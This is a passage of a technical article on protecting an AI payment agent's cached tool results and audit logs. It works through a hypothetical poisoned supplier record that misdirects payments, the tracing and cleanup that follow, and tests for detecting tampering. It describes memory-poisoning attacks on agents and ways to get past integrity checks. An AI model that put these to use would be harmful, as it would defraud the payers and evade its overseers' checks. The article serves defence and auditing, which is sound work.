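Many services also have a degraded mode for periods of heavy load. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* cites Google Search, which may sacrifice some accuracy when it is busy. The payments company can give up speed or postpone reports in this mode, but it must keep checking tags. Otherwise an attacker could turn off the checks by corrupting enough entries to trigger the mode.

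### An entry that was live for 47 minutes

Some poisoned entries pass the tag check, and the company discovers them only later. Suppose the contractor's employee with the stolen tagging key replaces Harlow's record at 10:05, changing 0193 to 7720. The company has not yet made the runtime look up account numbers itself or compare them with the last payment. At 10:52, a program that compares the hash of each cached result in the log with the hash from the original call finds a mismatch, and staff remove the entry.

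The log contains 23 reads of the false record, the first at 10:09. The last correct read was at 10:04, so investigators know when the change happened to within five minutes. They then follow the references in the log, first to everything the affected sessions produced and then to every session that read those products:

| Search | Sessions found | Summaries they wrote | Payments they made to 7720 |
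|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the false record? | 14 | 3 | 5 |
| Who read those 3 summaries? | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Who read that 1 summary? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 4 | 6 |

The second search matters because four sessions never touched the poisoned entry, yet one of them still paid the wrong account. Searching the summaries for "7720" would not have been enough, because only two of the four contain the number. Another says only that Harlow's bank details are up to date.

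Of the six payments, worth $59,000, four have reached the bank and two are still in the queue. The company should clean up in this order:

1. Cancel the two queued payments, ask the bank to recall the other four and hold any new payment to Harlow.
2. Preserve the false entry and anchor the log, because the employee can still rewrite anything after the last anchor.
3. Replace the Redis password and the tagging key, and remove the employee's access. Until then, the employee can put the false record back. Every cached entry will now fail its check, so the cap on repeat calls has to be in place first.
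4. End the 18 sessions and move their checkpoints and the four summaries to a store that agents can't read.
5. Fetch Harlow's record from the supplier database and raise its version counter.
6. Write the summaries again from checked sources, leaving until last the one that drew on the others.
7. Pay the six invoices under new idempotency keys, after an employee has confirmed with the bank what happened to each original payment.

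This method will also remove some harmless work, since a session may have written a correct note about another supplier after reading Harlow's record. Motwani's system had the same weakness because it labeled everything from a session with all the documents read during that session. Motwani didn't measure how much legitimate material this removed. Moving the summaries aside instead of deleting them lets staff recover the useful parts.

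### If nobody logged the cache hits

Without entries for cache hits, the log would show one call at 10:00 that returned 0193, followed by payments to 7720. The bank could identify the payments it had received, but the company could not reconstruct

- which sessions read the false record
- when the record changed
- whether the number came from the cache or the model invented it
- which summaries the false record had influenced without leaving the number in them

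If 160 sessions ran that morning, the company would have to suspect all of them instead of 18. Motwani's experiment gives some idea of how much a clean-up would miss. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had contained a planted item. Between 67% and 93% of the saved false items remained, depending on the model, when the agent's notes didn't record their sources, but none remained when the notes did.

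*MemAudit* (2026) offers a fallback for agents whose memory has already caused harm. It estimates how much each stored memory contributed to the harmful behavior, looks for memories that don't fit with the rest, and ranks the most suspicious for removal. This substantially reduced the success of attacks in two tests. But the ranking is only a guide to where to look, and an operator can't use it to prove to a bank or a court that a session read 7720.

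### Telling an attack from a fault

Most failed checks in a working system will probably come from ordinary faults. The runtime should reject the entry whatever the cause, but the pattern of failures helps staff decide how to respond:

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed serialization | Entries from before a software release fail, for every supplier | Check a preserved entry with the previous release |
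| Mistake in replacing a key | All failures involve one key identifier or one runtime process | Compare the lists of keys on each process |
| Clock error | Tags are valid but the times are wrong, usually on one machine | Compare that machine's clock with the others |
| Partial write | An entry is shorter than its length fields say | Look for a crash or full disk at that time |
| Attack | A few valuable entries fail, or a valid entry answers the wrong request | Compare the preserved bytes with a fresh result |

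The comparison in the last row is often the most informative. A failing disk may scramble or cut off a record, but it's very unlikely to change only the account number and produce another well-formed one. A release at the same time as the failure doesn't rule out an attack, since an attacker could wait for one.

Log checks can also produce false alarms. The page for waxseal, an open-source library that keeps hash-chained logs for agents, describes two incidents that motivated its design. In the first, a production system added fields to the data it hashed without recording a new format version, and every old row then failed verification. The page doesn't name the system, so outsiders can't confirm the story.

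The second incident involves Beads, a tool that stores agents' work. According to the waxseal library's page, Beads version 1.2.2 accidentally changed the database format. Beads' maintainers say the accidental releases were 1.2.0 and 1.2.1, on August 11, 2026, and that 1.2.2 was the recovery release. Running 1.2.1 once changed the database from format 53 to format 65, and the recovery release then refused to open it. This was a compatibility error, so of the two incidents, only the one in the unnamed system was a false tampering alarm. The Beads incident still supports waxseal's point that developers should plan for versions their software doesn't recognize.

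### Versioned formats and overlapping keys

waxseal stores a hash of the format's description with each log entry, so the format can't change without a new identifier. Its checking program reports an entry in an unknown format as "unverifiable", separately from one that is broken. For a log, staff should then find a program that knows the format. For a cache, the runtime can simply fetch the result again.

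An attacker might relabel an entry to exploit an older version of the protection method. In an audit log described in the documentation of TYPO3, a web publishing system, each row records the method that protects it, and the oldest method uses a hash without a secret key. Someone who could write to the database might label a new row as using that method and compute its hash. The software guards against this by setting a minimum version for the chain and comparing the version with an anchored copy.

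The company can introduce a new cache format in the same three stages as a new key, but a single outdated program can undo the change. The Beads recovery instructions start with upgrading every machine, because one remaining copy of version 1.2.1 would silently convert the database again.

Logs need a much longer overlap between old and new keys than caches do. TYPO3's *ADR-023* notes that discarding the old key for a log makes its older entries impossible to verify. The company should keep that key for as long as it keeps the log, somewhere the runtime can't reach, since anyone who has the key can also forge old entries.

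### Acceptance tests

Someone judging a deployment can try the following on a test copy with a dummy payment tool:

| Test | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Read an unchanged entry | The runtime uses it and logs a cache hit |
| Edit an entry, changing 0193 to 7720 | The tag check fails, the model never sees 7720, and the tool runs again |
| Move supplier 5120's entry to supplier 4417 | The tag is valid, but the runtime rejects the entry because the arguments don't match |
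| Replay an old entry after correcting the record | The runtime rejects it because the version counter has moved on |
| Remove the Redis expiry and read the entry after 11:00 | The runtime rejects it because the tagged expiry time has passed |
| Delete one entry | The tool runs again, with no alarm |
| Delete every entry | Staff receive an alert, and repeat calls stay under the cap |
| Edit an entry and disconnect the supplier database | The payment waits for an employee |
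| Cut the connection during a payment, then retry | The dummy tool records one payment |
| Delete a sentence from a summary | The tag check fails and the runtime writes a new summary |
| Change a middle log entry | The checking program reports a break at the next entry |
| Change a middle log entry and recompute all later hashes | The latest hash doesn't match the anchor |
| Change the final log entry | The latest hash doesn't match the anchor, if the anchor covers that entry |
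| Fork the log and show each version to a different reader | The readers find different hashes when they compare them, or one version doesn't match the shared anchor |
| Make the log unavailable before a payment | The runtime doesn't send the payment |

The tester should check what reached the model and the payment tool, since a runtime could log an error and still forward the false record. The first test matters as much as the others, because a runtime that rejected every entry would pass most of them. A deployment without a version counter will fail the replay test, and one without an anchor will fail the tests that require one.

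The last test may need a change to the logging software. If a write to the log fails, waxseal's integrations count the lost entry and let the agent continue. This is reasonable for a web search, but the payments company should configure its runtime to hold a payment it can't log.
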